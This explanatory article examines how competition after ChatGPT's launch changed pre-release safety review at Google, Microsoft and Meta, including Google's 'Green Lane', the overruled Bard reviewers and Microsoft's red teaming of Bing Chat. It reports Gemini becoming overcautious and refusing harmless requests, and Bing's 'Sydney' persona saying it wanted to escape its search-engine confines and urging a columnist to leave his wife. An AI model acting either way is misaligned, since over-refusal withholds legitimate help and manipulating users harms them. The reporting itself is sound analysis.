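# How competition from AI start-ups after ChatGPT changed safety review at large technology companies

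## Why large companies held back and a start-up released first

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI, a San Francisco company with about 300 staff, released ChatGPT, a free chatbot open to the public. Google and Meta had built comparable systems but had kept most of them from the public. Over the next few months Google, Meta and OpenAI's backer Microsoft hurried to release products of their own, and several large companies changed how they checked such products for safety. Sarah Myers West, who directs a policy-research organisation in New York, spoke of "a race to the bottom" in AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*. In such a race each developer cuts precautions because its rivals do or might, although all of them would prefer that none did. It is hard to check whether competition causes such cuts, because companies also change their safety checks for other reasons.

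Google, Microsoft and Meta were the incumbents, large companies with an established business, users and a reputation at stake whenever they released an AI product. OpenAI, a younger developer, was still a start-up in 2022 and had little existing business to protect, but by 2026 it was no longer a start-up.

### How the chatbot worked and who could build one

Chatbots like ChatGPT are built on a large language model. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) explains that developers make such a model by training a neural network, a program very loosely inspired by the brain, on vast amounts of human writing until it holds a map of how likely words are to appear near one another. The model can then produce a plausible continuation of a text, but this procedure does not check whether the continuation is true or harmful.

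GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier model, worked this way, and users found it tricky to get what they wanted from it. OpenAI addressed this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which it described in its launch post (OpenAI, 2022). Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked several answers to the same message from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model that scores answers, and it adjusted the chatbot over several rounds to earn higher scores. The company credited this technique with substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful output, so the training that made the chatbot pleasant to talk to was also part of the company's safety work.

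Little of the technology behind ChatGPT belonged to OpenAI alone. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) traces it to decades of research. Google had released the transformer, the software architecture behind this wave of AI systems, in 2017. Google also owned DeepMind, a leading London laboratory that had recently presented a chatbot trained with human feedback and able to access the internet, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. Other start-ups were active too. Former Google researchers had founded Character.AI, Cohere, Adept and Inflection; former OpenAI staff had founded Anthropic; and Stability AI had released the image generator Stable Diffusion.

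OpenAI seems to have been ahead mostly in its willingness to release, not in its technology. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and so not a neutral judge, dismissed ChatGPT as "nothing revolutionary". Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech who had less at stake, told The Philadelphia Inquirer for its January 2023 report *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* that the underlying technology was not necessarily better than Google's or Meta's. But he added that OpenAI had gained a real advantage by letting the public use its models for two years and collecting their ratings of the answers. Holding a system back therefore put a company at a disadvantage even before ChatGPT appeared.

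### The launch

OpenAI had low expectations for ChatGPT. Kahn reports that its team started building the chatbot in early 2022, but test users were unsure what to talk to it about. The company turned for a while to expert chatbots for particular professions, but those also ran into trouble, partly because it lacked the right data. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that about 200 people tried the early version and that OpenAI had to pay them. Liam Fedus, an OpenAI research leader, told The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) that the system "couldn't even do arithmetic". Weeks before the launch, the executive team spent an entire meeting discussing whether to release it, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch, Dev Day*.

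Accounts differ on why OpenAI released ChatGPT, which affects how far back the competitive pressure can be traced. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had heard that Anthropic was preparing a chatbot and did not want to come second. Forbes, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), reported that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in the autumn but reversed course in November, after the expert versions failed to catch on internally and while Stable Diffusion and similar tools were drawing wide attention. Brockman says OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, a much stronger model, around August 2022, and he wanted to test the serving infrastructure in public before GPT-4's release, a reason that does not involve competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, writes in *Reflections* that a demo would show people something important about the future and help OpenAI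 make its models better and safer. Kahn mentions another possible reason, that OpenAI was raising money at the time, though the company called the timing a coincidence.

OpenAI may have wanted both to test its servers and to release before Anthropic. Brockman and Altman described their decision years later and had good reason to leave rivals out, while the press accounts rely on what insiders told journalists. It is credible but unproven that rivalry influenced the release. If it did, the pressure began among start-ups, before any large incumbent felt it.

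The public response far exceeded what OpenAI had planned for. Willison (2023) quotes The Atlantic on a betting pool in which employees guessed how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people used it within five days. *ChatGPT just turned one* (Teo) attributes the familiar figure of 100 million users within two months to an estimate by Similarweb, an outside web-analytics firm. OpenAI itself reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 1.2 billion in autumn 2026, according to disclosures collected by the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 in *Chatgpt发布4周年* (2026).

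### What review before release consists of

Precautionary review is any check before release that can delay, change or stop the release. Companies combine its several forms differently.

Internal review is the most common explanation for why large companies held back. At Meta, according to an anonymous source quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, employees had to answer questions about a project's risks before launching a product or even publishing research, including how outsiders might misinterpret the work. Public relations staff reviewed some projects, as did compliance experts, who checked that products followed a 2011 agreement on user data with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator. Much of this review protected Meta at least as directly as it protected users. The newspaper also noted that big companies had less established processes for vetting AI's ethical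 implications than for vetting privacy or data security.

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully, to find faults before users do. Both employees and outsiders can do it. Nathan Labenz, whom 80,000 Hours interviewed in November 2023, was an outside tester on OpenAI's red team in 2022. How much testers find depends heavily on the testing window, the time between receiving a model and its release. Developers usually write up the results in a system card, a public document on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Several developers later also published safety frameworks, policies that state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them.

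A developer can also release a system in stages, first to a few people and then to more as problems are found. Google did this from August 2022 with a limited version of its chatbot in a test app. Under OpenAI's variant, "iterative deployment", experience with each public model informs the safeguards of the next. In its launch post, OpenAI said that ChatGPT would sometimes follow harmful instructions or show bias and that the content filter would miss some unsafe material, and it asked users to report what they found. Altman still defends gradual release as the best way to make AI safe, and others in the field agree that real-world harms appear only once people use a system. Some AI ethicists answered that a rush to market would expose billions of people to the risks before specialists had studied them.

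The argument for staged release has merit, but its defenders tend to overlook that a stage is a check only if the developer can stop there. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, so it went through its stages faster than anyone could have evaluated them.

Formal arrangements can mislead about who can stop a launch. Reviewers generally advise executives, who make the decision. A chief executive can override a review body, as Google's did soon after ChatGPT appeared, when he wanted its review council to drop its customary caution, according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023). A board's power lies largely in choosing and dismissing the chief executive, which an expert witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI described as a particularly important duty, Piedmont Exedra reported. But directors can use that power only in response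 to things they know about. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, testified in the same case that the board was not told about major developments, including the launch of ChatGPT, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Many employees outside the project, some of them in safety roles, did not know of the launch either. This suggests that the people with a formal right to stop the launch had little opportunity to do so, though it does not prove that nobody reviewed ChatGPT.

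Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's Ethical AI team, doubted that groups like it had ever held much power. "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting," she told The Philadelphia Inquirer.

### Why the same product was a different bet

Google risked losing search revenue if it released a chatbot. Search brought in $120 billion in the first nine months of 2022, by Kahn's figures, or about 60% of the company's revenue, and a chatbot that gives one answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links. A chatbot could also increase Google's liability if an answer was harmful or plagiarised, because the answer would come from Google itself rather than from a site it linked to. Employees had sent memos for years about putting chat into search, but they also understood why management hesitated.

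Large companies also held back to protect their reputations. Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 and Meta's science model Galactica in November 2022 both caused scandals that led the companies to withdraw them within days. Meta's other 2022 chatbot, Blenderbot, stayed online, but people found it boring, which LeCun blamed on Meta's caution about content.

OpenAI had much less revenue to protect. Documents that Kahn saw projected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022 and a net loss of $544.5 million. On his figures, Google's search business took in OpenAI's annual revenue in less than two hours. OpenAI had no advertising business for a chatbot to undercut, and it had a great deal to gain. Microsoft agreed in January 2023 to invest up to $10 billion more, and OpenAI was forecasting revenue above $1 billion for 2024. Releasing before rivals could also bring a first-mover advantage, a lasting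 gain in users, data or revenue. Noam Shazeer, the founder of Character.AI, said that engagement rose by more than 30% the first time he applied user feedback to his chatbots. The public was also more forgiving of OpenAI. A Google employee told The Philadelphia Inquirer that OpenAI had "fewer sins to pay for" than the incumbents and could get away with more for the time being.

Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty* connected this asymmetry to the business scholar Clayton Christensen's "innovator's dilemma", in which successful companies protect their existing business, leaving them open to nimbler competitors with less to lose. The article also gave an example of the same pressure between smaller developers. OpenAI had built guardrails into its image generator DALL-E 2, and then Stable Diffusion offered a similar service with far fewer limits and took much of the attention.

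ChatGPT left most of an incumbent's risks from releasing a chatbot unchanged, but it gave incumbents more to lose by waiting. Gebru thought that Google had previously lacked a business reason to risk its reputation and might now see a threat to its core business, "so maybe they should take a risk". Google also risked losing more staff, since some of its best researchers had already left for companies that would release their work. This pressure is the most plausible way for competition to weaken review, even if no one cares less about safety. Each week of checking sets a company back further once a rival's product is on the market, and the people who bear the losses can overrule the reviewers.

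Some of the caution before ChatGPT was not about users' safety. Google employees complained that good technology went unreleased because the company feared bad publicity, and the worry about advertising space was unrelated to safety. A company that dropped that part of its caution would release faster without making anyone less safe.

### What would count as evidence

Speed of release is therefore weak evidence by itself that safety review changed. Google launched its chatbot Bard in March 2023, and according to the AI Now Institute's article, ChatGPT "probably" pushed others towards deployment. That may well be right, but the timing of a release doesn't show what happened to the safety checks before it.

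Changes to the review itself are better evidence. A company may cut testing from months to days, lose or disband its review teams, or loosen the requirements in its safety framework. Its executives may overrule reviewers or change their assessments, and it may publish a system card weeks after the model, or never. Such changes are stronger evidence when a document or a named witness ties them to a competitor. Some evidence of this kind existed by January 2023. Meta employees were circulating memos that urged faster approval of AI products, and Google had reportedly proposed a "green lane" to shorten its assessments. The memos and the proposal show that people wanted faster review, but not that the companies then sped it up.

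Each sign also has innocent explanations. Automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks, so a shorter testing period need not mean fewer tests. Comparing what the evaluators covered is more useful than comparing how long they took. A model that is only a small step beyond the last one needs less examination, though this does not explain a short review of a major new model. Experienced reviewers can also work faster because they know where the faults usually are. Smaller teams may reflect ordinary cost cutting. Google laid off 12,000 people in January 2023, while technology shares were falling, and some reviewers would probably have lost their jobs even if ChatGPT had not been released. But cost cutting alone does not explain a review team shrinking much more than the rest of the company.

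The sources need the same treatment, because many of those who describe weakened review have a grievance. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Google had fired Gebru over a paper that criticised large language models. Rumman Chowdhury, who predicted in the same article that companies would increasingly sideline their internal critics, had led an ethics team at Twitter until Musk disbanded it. Musk's lawyer has contended that Altman released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review. The expert who discussed this in court answered on the assumption that the lawyer would prove it. A grievance does not make any of these people wrong, and insiders who have fallen out with a company are often the only ones willing to talk about it. Company spokespeople, who all said in January 2023 that careful review continued, have an interest of their own. Dated internal documents and numbers that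 both sides accept deserve more weight than either side's statements.

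## Google: from withholding chatbots to launching Bard

Between 2020 and 2022, when no rival had a popular chatbot, Google refused to release its own to the public. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, it released Bard, which drew in part on the technology it had held back. Comparing the two decisions therefore shows fairly directly what had changed. The evidence includes slides, screenshots, a recording, statements by named people, and accounts from anonymous insiders.

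### Meena and LaMDA

Around 2018 Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google's YouTube, began building a chatbot as a side project. Google trained the chatbot, Meena, on 40 billion words of public social media conversations and described it in a 2020 research paper. Noam Shazeer, who had helped develop the transformer, joined the project. The team added data and computing power and renamed the chatbot LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. This history comes from *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Fox Business.

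The team first wanted a limited release like that of GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI shared with researchers but withheld from the public. De Freitas and Shazeer also asked Google to build the chatbot into Google Assistant, a voice helper with more than 500 million monthly users, and later to offer a public demo. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, played two prerecorded conversations with it on stage in 2021, but executives would not let the public try it. Pichai asked both men to stay but did not promise a release, and they left in late 2021 to found Character.AI.

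Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the Meena chatbot until 2020, told the Journal that Google's leaders had rejected its release because it fell short of the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Google had adopted those principles in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract. The seven principles, as listed by Search Engine Land, include that AI should avoid unfair bias and "be built and tested for safety". They were too general to determine whether a chatbot should be released. Any language model of that period would sometimes produce a biased or false sentence, so the decision depended on how much risk management would accept.

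Current and former employees told the Journal that fear for Google's reputation and its search advertising also weighed against a release. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was by then running a competing start-up, denied that Google had been cautious at all. In *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* he said that "they weren't willing to undermine their existing revenue streams and business models". Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google fired after he claimed that LaMDA was sentient, said that the company had considered a release in May 2022 but dropped the idea when his claims caused controversy inside Google.

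The technology may also not have been good enough to release. Fortune (2023) reported that the novelist Robin Sloan tested a Google writing assistant before ChatGPT came out and soon found it of little use to him. A Google spokesman told the Journal that a research prototype is a long way from a reliable product that people can safely use every day.

Formal review probably played a smaller part in these refusals than the talk of principles suggests. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, with exceptions for research papers, some work for cloud customers, and research in sensitive areas such as biometrics or children. Their account comes from an investigation based on 18 current and former workers and internal documents, reprinted in Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

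In Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, an anonymous former employee said that requests for review arrived through an online form with no deadlines or alerts, that many reviewers had no technical background, and that product teams could refuse to run the tests reviewers asked for. If this is right, some of the process that Google later sped up was simply disorganised. It would also mean that the chatbot stayed inside Google mainly because executives wanted it there, a decision they could reverse.

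### The code red and the Green Lane

Google changed its approach to chatbots within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. In December 2022, Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times that Google's management had declared a "code red". A second Times report, published in January and reprinted by Khaleej Times, drew on unnamed insiders and a slide presentation that the Times had reviewed. Less than two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, the Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of senior executives, met to discuss Google's plans. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, returned at the invitation of chief executive Sundar Pichai to review the AI strategy. The company intended to unveil more than 20 products in 2023 and to demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features.

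The slides also described a "Green Lane" initiative, under which Google pushed the employees who check whether technology is fair and ethical to approve AI products faster. Google planned to find ways for the teams developing AI to review their own work, and to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would take when releasing the technology. For the search chatbot, it still gave priority to getting facts right, ensuring safety and keeping out misinformation. For other products it set a lower standard, and would try to curb hateful, dangerous or false output without expecting to prevent it.

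Google's plan is unusually good evidence of how competition affected safety review, because it came from the company itself in the weeks after a competitor's launch. The Philadelphia Inquirer described the Green Lane as a proposal, but the Times reported that Google had already established it. The word "recalibrate" is more troubling than the fast track because it concerns how much risk Google would accept, whereas a fast track could be harmless if reviewers had been wasting time. Self-review is also troubling. A former employee told Fox Business that promotion at Google depended on launching products, and a team in that position has a strong incentive to approve its own work.

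Google was preparing to accept more risk even though its own analysis, included in the same presentation, suggested that its filters were weaker than OpenAI's. Google's tools for recognising hateful, toxic, sexual and violent content did worse in every category than OpenAI's did by OpenAI's own figures, and they also fell short of human accuracy.

Kent Walker, Google's chief lawyer and a member of the review council, told the council at a meeting that Pichai was pushing hard for release and that it should fast-track AI projects, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, which reprints a Times report of April 2023. Some of the executives replied that they would maintain safety standards. Jen Gennai, who directed the Responsible Innovation group that checked projects against the AI principles, attended the meeting and later told her staff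 about it. She described Walker's message as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." The Times reviewed a recording of Gennai's account to her staff, so the quotation gives Walker's words only as she remembered them.

Gennai gave her own group a similar message in December. Google scores products for release readiness in several categories, and a product needs 100% in some of them, such as child safety. According to Bloomberg, Gennai said that fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, might not have to reach 99%, and that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for a launch. She was speaking loosely, and nobody can convert 85% into a number of biased answers without the formula behind the scores. But as head of the reviewing group, she was telling reviewers to expect a lower pass mark, and Bloomberg's sources linked this to the faster pace of releases.

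### How Google reviewed Bard

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a chatbot for its search engine Bing. Google's promotional material included an answer from Bard that credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years earlier. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February as the error became known.

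Google's employees also criticised Bard. That month one of them wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong on simple facts. When Google asked staff to test Bard shortly before its release, one called it "a pathological liar", according to screenshots that Bloomberg saw. Another wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third that its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. These messages show that warnings reached a large internal audience, but not how often Bard gave dangerous advice, because the employees who chose the questions were trying to expose its faults.

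Before the formal review in March, Gennai's group had documented concerns that chatbots could produce false information, harm users who became emotionally attached to them, and help people carry out mass harassment online. Two of her reviewers then submitted a risk evaluation of Bard. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that the reviewers had recommended blocking the release because they believed Bard was not ready despite its safeguards. The same people said Gennai then removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources also said she had overruled the evaluation.

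Gennai disputed this. She told the Times that reviewers had no role in deciding whether to proceed because Bard was an experiment, and that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms". She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had sent the resulting analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business, who considered "a limited experimental launch" appropriate with stronger guardrails, disclaimers and further training. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March. Business Insider's *Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard* (2023) quotes a company representative as saying that commentators and users widely recognised that Google had released it "conservatively, with significant caution and limits".

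Gennai does not deny in any of these statements that her reviewers opposed the launch or that she edited their document, but she says a recommendation did not belong there. The two sides disagree about how severe the edited document made the risks appear. Both could be partly right, since an editor can lengthen a list of risks and soften the description of each one. The press reports do not reproduce either version of the evaluation. It matters more whether the senior leaders knew that two reviewers wanted to stop the launch. Gennai says they received the analysis after she had changed it, and she did not tell either newspaper that she had passed on the objection separately.

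Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had decided by December that the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an experiment. In March, Gennai gave the same label as her reason for keeping reviewers out of the decision to launch. Google could therefore keep its review process, and even add to its list of risks, while removing the reviewers' power to recommend against a release. Competition would more plausibly weaken review at a large company in this way than through an order to skip it.

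The experimental launch had some merit. Google limited who could use Bard at first, and some employees believed that it had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. But Google could not control how people used it. At a company-wide meeting shortly before the release, employees asked why the first big application of a system that was bad at facts should be search. Krawczyk, who was presenting the product, answered that "Bard is not search" but admitted that "we can't stop users from trying to use it like search" (Fortune, 2023).

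The anonymous former employee told Fox Business that some staff had wanted to examine Bard's training data after seeing worrying early results, and that managers had refused because "we are losing to ChatGPT". Google answered that these were old claims from one person and did not represent how it launches AI products. The source may also have been among the people who spoke to the Times a year earlier, so this account does not count as independent confirmation.

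Google's explanation to the Journal is better evidence. The company said that it often reassesses its conditions for releasing products and that, because there was so much excitement, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. It also said that LaMDA had become safer and more accurate over the years, which would justify deciding differently in 2023 than in 2020. The excitement and the improvements probably both mattered. But better technology would have made the reviewers' job easier, and it does not explain why Google lowered its standards at the same time.

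The new pace continued after the launch. Victor reported in *Google’s ‘Wartime’ Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture* that managers told the Bard staff to work at "Bard speed". Legal reviews of new features could start and end in a day, and a feature that might once have taken a quarter to prepare took a week. Legal review is not safety review, and a small feature may need only a day, but the figures show that managers had come to want shorter reviews.

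Google's ethics reviewers also lost staff and influence. Google had promised in 2021 to double its AI ethics team, but its responsible AI team lost at least three members in the January 2023 layoffs, including its head of governance and programs. Employees told Bloomberg that managers had instructed safety and ethics staff not to get in the way of generative AI products. Google later broke up Gennai's group and moved the group's work to its compliance and trust-and-safety teams. The former employee said that risk assessments then focused less on how a model might affect users and more on the risk to Google's business. That claim comes from one unnamed person, though it would fit the December 2022 presentation, in which Google named copyright, privacy and antitrust as the main risks.

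### Public failures and a missing report

In February 2024, the image generator in Gemini, Google's new name for Bard, produced images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before Google turned the feature back on.

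This failure does not fit the former employee's claim that Google had stopped caring about fairness. Google had built a fairness measure into the product but had not checked how it affected ordinary historical requests. A longer review would have had a good chance of catching the problem, which took no special skill to find. A similar failure occurred a few months later, when AI Overviews, the feature that puts a machine-written answer above Google's search results, showed users advice to eat rocks.

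Google then appears to have improved without slowing down. Big Technology, a newsletter about the industry, reported in late 2025 that the company was moving faster and had gone the year without a comparable embarrassment. Insiders credited Pichai, who had called the image failure "completely unacceptable" in a memo and had reorganised the company. This suggests that speed does not always produce more errors, but the evidence covers only mistakes that users can see and ridicule. A model could give dangerous help to a few skilled people without causing that kind of scandal.

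Outsiders depend on what developers publish to judge such dangers. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet, but published no system card with it. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) compared this with three public commitments. At the White House in July 2023, Google had pledged to publish a report for every major release more powerful than the existing state of the art, covering safety evaluations, the model's limitations and adversarial test results. It accepted a G7 code of conduct with a similar duty in October 2023 and made further transparency promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

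Google told Fortune on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later it had still published nothing, and the model card came out later that month. Google also did not answer when asked whether it had given the model to the British or American government institutes that evaluate AI systems, although the British institute had examined earlier Gemini models.

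If the card's statement is true, Google completed the evaluations before the release and only the write-up was missing, so a late card does not prove that Google tested less. But users had the model for weeks before anyone outside could check that statement, too late for critics to influence the launch. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, said that companies unable to keep such basic promises were "clearly releasing models too quickly". Competition is a likely reason, but political pressure had also eased. The Trump administration had rescinded the previous government's executive order on AI, and Vice President JD Vance had called for putting growth ahead of safety. A company may break a voluntary promise even without competition if nobody is likely to enforce it.

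### Whether haste or delay cost Google more

Investors may have sold Google shares in February 2023, erasing $100 billion of its market value, because Bard was careless or because it made Google look behind Microsoft, which had just presented its own chatbot. It is impossible to tell which from a single day's trading. Moving slowly also had commercial risks. Bloomberg mentioned reports that Samsung was considering replacing Google with Bing as the search engine on its devices. As late as 2024, Google seemed to be in trouble, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026).

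Google's search revenue and Alphabet's market value suffered no lasting damage. Big Technology reported that search revenue grew by 15% in the third quarter of 2025, to $56.56 billion, although ChatGPT had reached 800 million users. Alphabet gained nearly $1 trillion in market value between mid-October and late November of that year, about ten times what it had lost over Bard's mistake. Fortune (2025) attributed the gain to enthusiasm for Google's AI work and to Warren Buffett's purchase of a $4.9 billion stake.

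In February 2023, Pichai told employees that some of Google's most successful products were not first to market but earned users' trust over time. The later figures support that view better than they support the code red. Google might argue that search survived because the company rushed to add AI, and it does say that people search more because they like the AI responses. That may justify building the products quickly, but it is a much weaker reason for overriding the Bard reviewers, since a few more weeks of work in the spring of 2023 would hardly have changed Google's revenue in 2025. Executives could not have known this at the time, and their fear of losing search was enough to change the review, whether or not that fear was well founded.

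### Google's releases in 2026

By May 2026 Google had 900 million regular Gemini users, more than double the number a year earlier. It was rebuilding its main search box to handle long chatbot-style conversations and adding a feature to YouTube that answers questions with text and videos. Axios' *How Google plans to win the AI war* (2026) noted that Google has far more scale and cash flow than OpenAI or Anthropic, "but also a vast empire it has to defend". Google also had a large business to defend in 2022, which was one reason it kept LaMDA from the public. It now defends that business by adding AI to its most popular products, where a fault missed in review can affect far more people than used Bard at first.

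Google still uses staged release. When it announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September 2026, it restricted access at first, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). A company can have commercial reasons for such a limit, such as a shortage of computing capacity, so the restriction alone is weak evidence of stricter review. It does give Google time to find faults while few people have the model, but this helps only if whoever finds a serious fault has the power to delay the wider release, which the two reviewers who objected to Bard did not have.

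## Microsoft and Meta: fast launches, smaller ethics teams and automated review

Microsoft was a distant second to Google in web search and had far less advertising revenue to lose to a chatbot. When it relaunched its search engine Bing with a chatbot in February 2023, it told investors that each percentage point of the market it took from Google would be worth $2 billion a year, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. Microsoft therefore had the same reasons as a start-up to move fast in search, although it also had an established reputation to lose. Meta did not compete in web search, and its safety review changed more slowly.

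### A start-up's model inside an incumbent

Microsoft was worried about its AI rivals years before ChatGPT. In 2019 Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, sent a four-page email with the subject line "thoughts on OpenAI" to Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates, the co-founder. *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024) describes the email, a heavily redacted copy of which became public through the US Justice Department's antitrust investigation of Google. Scott admitted that he had been "highly dismissive" of what OpenAI and Google were attempting, but became "very, very worried" when he compared Google's ability to train models with Microsoft's. Microsoft had needed about six months to train one of its own models because its infrastructure was inadequate, and he judged the company to be "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of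 its machine learning. Nadella copied in the chief financial officer and replied that this was "why I want us to do this".

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that year, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*. Nadella testified about these investments in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which Microsoft was also a defendant. He said the partnership had a clear commercial element from the start. Microsoft gave OpenAI steep discounts on computing and expected marketing benefits in return.

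In his email, Scott tied the investment directly to named rivals, but he was writing about computing power and staff, and the published passages do not mention safety review. The investment affected review later, because it allowed Microsoft to launch a chatbot built on a model it had not trained. Two companies then had to agree on whether a model was ready, and both stood to gain from releasing it.

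Microsoft and OpenAI created a joint Deployment Safety Board to review AI models. Microsoft described the board in its submission to the British government's AI safety summit, dated 26 October 2023 in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*, 2023). A model that reaches capability thresholds set by the two companies must go through review before its first release or before another product uses it. Microsoft said that the board's processes dated from 2021 and that GPT-4 had gone through them.

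### What Microsoft tested before Bing Chat

In 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Users taught it to produce racist messages, and Microsoft took it down in less than a day. Scott said in February 2023 that the company had concluded from Tay that it needed to "get serious about responsible A.I. safety and ethics", not that it should stop building such things (quoted in Mollman, 2023, *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now*). He added that because of this preparation, OpenAI's new model met less resistance inside Microsoft than one might imagine.

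According to the New York Times report excerpted in *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!*, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft raised concerns about a chatbot the company was planning in about May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. They warned in several documents that the technology behind it could fill Facebook groups with falsehoods, make people worse at thinking critically and weaken society's shared basis of fact. A few more weeks of testing would not have settled these objections, because such harms depend on what millions of people do with a product.

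In *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft describes its own testing. In late summer 2022, its staff and OpenAI's began red teaming GPT-4 with no added safeguards. Experts from several disciplines later red teamed the Bing chatbot itself in "numerous rounds", and other testers looked for ordinary faults. Microsoft also partly automated its testing. Staff wrote templates for conversations that could turn harmful, a program played the user, and GPT-4 labelled the resulting conversations. Staff refined the labelling guidelines until GPT-4's labels largely agreed with those of human experts. Filters screened users' messages and the chatbot's answers. Microsoft then opened the product only to people on a waiting list.

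The programme was serious and lasted about half a year. But Microsoft published the account in April 2023, two months after the launch, and gave no figures for testers, hours or faults found. It is also unclear how much of the automated test existed at launch. Templates cover only the failures their writers have thought of.

The public launch on 7 February contained mistakes that a simple check would have caught. Microsoft's search chief asked the chatbot to summarise the clothing company Gap's earnings report. The chatbot gave an adjusted operating margin of 5.9% when the report said 3.9%, and it forecast sales growth when Gap expected a decline. Dmitri Brereton, an independent researcher, found these errors by comparing the answers with the report (Gordon, 2023, *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo*). Microsoft replied that it expected mistakes during the preview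 period and needed users' feedback to correct them.

### Sydney

A week after the launch, New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a long conversation in which the chatbot said that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the confines of a search engine, and that it loved him. It also tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Other users posted hostile or rambling exchanges. On 17 February Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges each, a limit it later raised. The company said that very long chats could produce repetitive or unhelpful answers, or an unintended tone, and called the problem "conversational drift".

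Scott defended the release, telling Roose, "These are things that would be impossible to discover in the lab," according to Fortune (2023). This is the usual argument for releasing in stages, and Microsoft did find a quick remedy once it understood the problem. But the chatbot had already been outside the lab for months. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* found that Microsoft had tested it publicly in India in November 2022, and that users had complained then about its behaviour after long conversations. One early tester reported on a Microsoft forum that the chatbot had said "You are wasting your time and energy", and another wrote that Microsoft should remove it or fix it completely. Semafor found that the customer service representative answering them did not seem to understand what the testers were talking about.

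Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, at first said that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type". The complaints were on Microsoft's own forum, so most likely nobody passed them on to the people deciding on the launch. OpenAI had also warned Microsoft that an early version of the model could give "inaccurate or bizarre" answers in Bing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*.

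Nadella openly aimed the launch at Google, telling The Verge that the company was the "800-pound gorilla" in search and that he hoped to make it "come out and show that they can dance". His remarks tie the launch to competition with Google, but they do not show that Microsoft cut its tests short. The stronger criticism is that Microsoft tested for months, collected warnings and released the product without acting on them. A company under less pressure could have made the same mistake, though it would have had more time to review the posts on its own forum.

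### The test in India

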